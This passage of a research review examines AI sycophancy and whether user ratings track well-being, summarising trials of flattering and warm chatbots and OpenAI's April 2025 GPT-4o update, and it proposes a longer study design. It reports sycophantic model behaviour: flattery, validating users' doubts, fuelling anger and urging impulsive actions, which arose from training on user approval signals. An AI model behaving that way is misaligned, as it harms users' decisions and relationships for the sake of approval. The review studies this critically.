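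In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited a sample of Americans that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed 1,364 of them. Over three weeks, participants either had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or took only the surveys.

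People who talked to the flattering version found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who talked to the neutral version. The averages were a fifth of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.20). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who talked to the neutral version would be more satisfied about 56% of the time.

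This is a small effect on a measure the researchers planned but classed as exploratory. Three of the four main outcomes did not differ significantly from those with the neutral model: how well other people understood participants, how open participants were to being wrong, and how favourably participants saw themselves. Flattery did affect the fourth, making people more inclined to take personal problems to the AI rather than to friends and family (d = 0.19). The strength of people's social ties, their agreeableness and their prior trust in AI advice made no significant difference to the main outcomes.

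In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6% said they would most want to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So people may have accurately reported how a conversation felt, and a developer would be wrong only to treat their answers as a judgment of the advice.

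### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had the same problem with a released model. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update within three days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual pre-release tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It had no test for sycophancy that could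 have blocked the release.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is the company's explanation of its own mistake, and it includes no figures on how users fared. But the case shows that several approval signals can be favourable at once for a model that its developer soon judges unfit to keep in service. Here, all of those signals came from the same short period of use.

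### What prolonged use does to ratings and well-being

Almost all the ratings that developers train on come from single conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how well first impressions last. (Hannah Rose Kirk led both this trial and PRISM.) They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager to build a relationship. They randomly assigned a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

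The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones. Positive numbers mean a higher score for the warmer versions.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was, average over the month | +0.2 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6 points |
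| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations |

A developer who asked people after one conversation would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting appeal nearly threefold. The last two rows combine questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05, so the warmer versions can't have helped or harmed it much on average over this period. These results compare warmer and colder versions of the same model, so they don't show how either compares with using no AI.

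Some individuals may still have been affected. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who grew more attached to the model while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependence, and found this pattern in 23% of people. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more will show the pattern. The classification relies on self-reported sadness and liking over a few weeks, so it is not a diagnosis of dependence.

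Tailoring models to individuals, an obvious response to disagreement, hasn't yet been shown to improve well-being. In the same trial, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on emotional or social health. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to five days of relationship advice from an ordinary model, a model that remembered their earlier conversations, or a model given a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. People's views of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. But neither trial tested whether a model that had learned a person's values served that person better.

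Observational studies can cover longer periods and more natural use, but they are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found no significant direct association between heavier use and later well-being among people who kept using social chatbots (−0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.09). The estimate excludes people who had stopped, whether because the chatbot harmed them or because they no longer needed it.

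### When use changes the preference

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies how people's preferences affect their ratings and how use affects their preferences. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI model or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. The main analysis covers 944 people.

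Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it were 1.2 points more satisfied on the study's rating scale than those who got a person. AI had no such clear advantage among people who had wanted a human. An LLM judge rated the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference probably came from what people wanted and expected. Thumbs-up buttons and public leaderboards collect ratings from people who decided to use AI, and those ratings may overestimate the satisfaction of people who use it only because nobody else is available.

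The five-minute conversation also changed which partner people wanted in future. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred regardless of which partner they had originally wanted.

A 28-day trial with OpenAI tested whether this lasts. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, 981 people said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. They could say yes to both.

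| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The lack of change in the non-personal group suggests that personal conversations caused the shift, rather than the passing of a month. This evidence is weaker because the groups already differed before the trial began, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large in groups of over 300. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and the kinds of people who dropped out may have differed between groups. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, which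 deals with part of the problem.

The shift doesn't show that anyone was worse off. People may have learned that AI was more helpful than they had thought, which would be a good reason to change their minds. According to another report on the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but people also socialized slightly less and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The coefficients are small, at −0.02 for both loneliness and socializing and +0.10 for dependence. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and the dependence scale from 1 to 5, according to OpenAI's own report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain the changes in loneliness and socializing.

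Anyone measuring satisfaction has to decide when to ask. After a month, a model that serves people's original preferences may score worse than one that has changed what they want. Recording people's preferences before they start using a model would at least show how much of their later approval reflects a change in those preferences.

### A study that would test the measures

Researchers could test whether a measure tracks welfare by randomly assigning people to versions of one model that differ only on that measure. For coverage, they might build three versions whose answers represent few, some or most of the views on a question, as judged by people who hold them. Two versions could miss a peak in the middle, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth. A fourth group would use no AI, so that the researchers could separate the model's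 effects from changes that would have happened anyway.

Keeping everything else equal would be difficult, because an answer that covers more views is usually longer. The researchers could ask every version for answers of similar length. Before the trial starts, separate raters could check that the versions are equally accurate and warm.

Participants would use their version for about six months for real decisions, such as those about money, work and family. Before the start, the researchers would publish the groups they planned to compare and the outcomes they planned to record:

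- **At each conversation:** whether the answer represents the person's view, and how much they like it.
- **After a month:** which of two unlabelled answers to their own earlier question they now think was better, once they have seen the relevant facts.
- **After six months:** whether they regret the decision, how it turned out in concrete terms such as debt or employment, and how they score on a standard well-being questionnaire.
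- **From someone else:** how a partner or friend whom the participant named at the start thinks a shared decision or conflict turned out.

Concrete outcomes matter because general well-being depends on many things besides a chatbot. A model could give much better advice about loans without measurably changing anyone's overall happiness. Luck also affects concrete outcomes, so a good decision can turn out badly, and only an average over many people would show whether they were making better decisions.

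To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 390 people per version, or 780 in total. Detecting that the effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger in one group than in another of equal size would take about 3,100 people in total. If the smaller group makes up only a tenth of participants, the total rises to about 8,700, so it would make sense to recruit minorities beyond their share of the population and reweight the overall results.

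Measuring well-being at the start would reduce the number of participants needed. In *Living with AI Companions*, earlier well-being predicted later well-being with a coefficient of about 0.75. If the correlation is that high, adjusting for earlier well-being removes over half of the variation between people (0.75² ≈ 0.56), so about 1,400 people would need to finish the study instead of 3,100. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for a month, so these numbers are achievable, but six months would be harder, and the researchers would have to keep collecting outcomes from people who stop using the model.

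The main result would be whether versions that score higher on coverage lead to better outcomes, measured separately for each group. If people who used the high-coverage version felt better represented but made no better decisions, coverage would still be a sound measure of representation, but developers would need a different measure of the quality of advice. If decisions improved for the majority but not for a minority, a higher average coverage score would be evidence of better service only for the majority.
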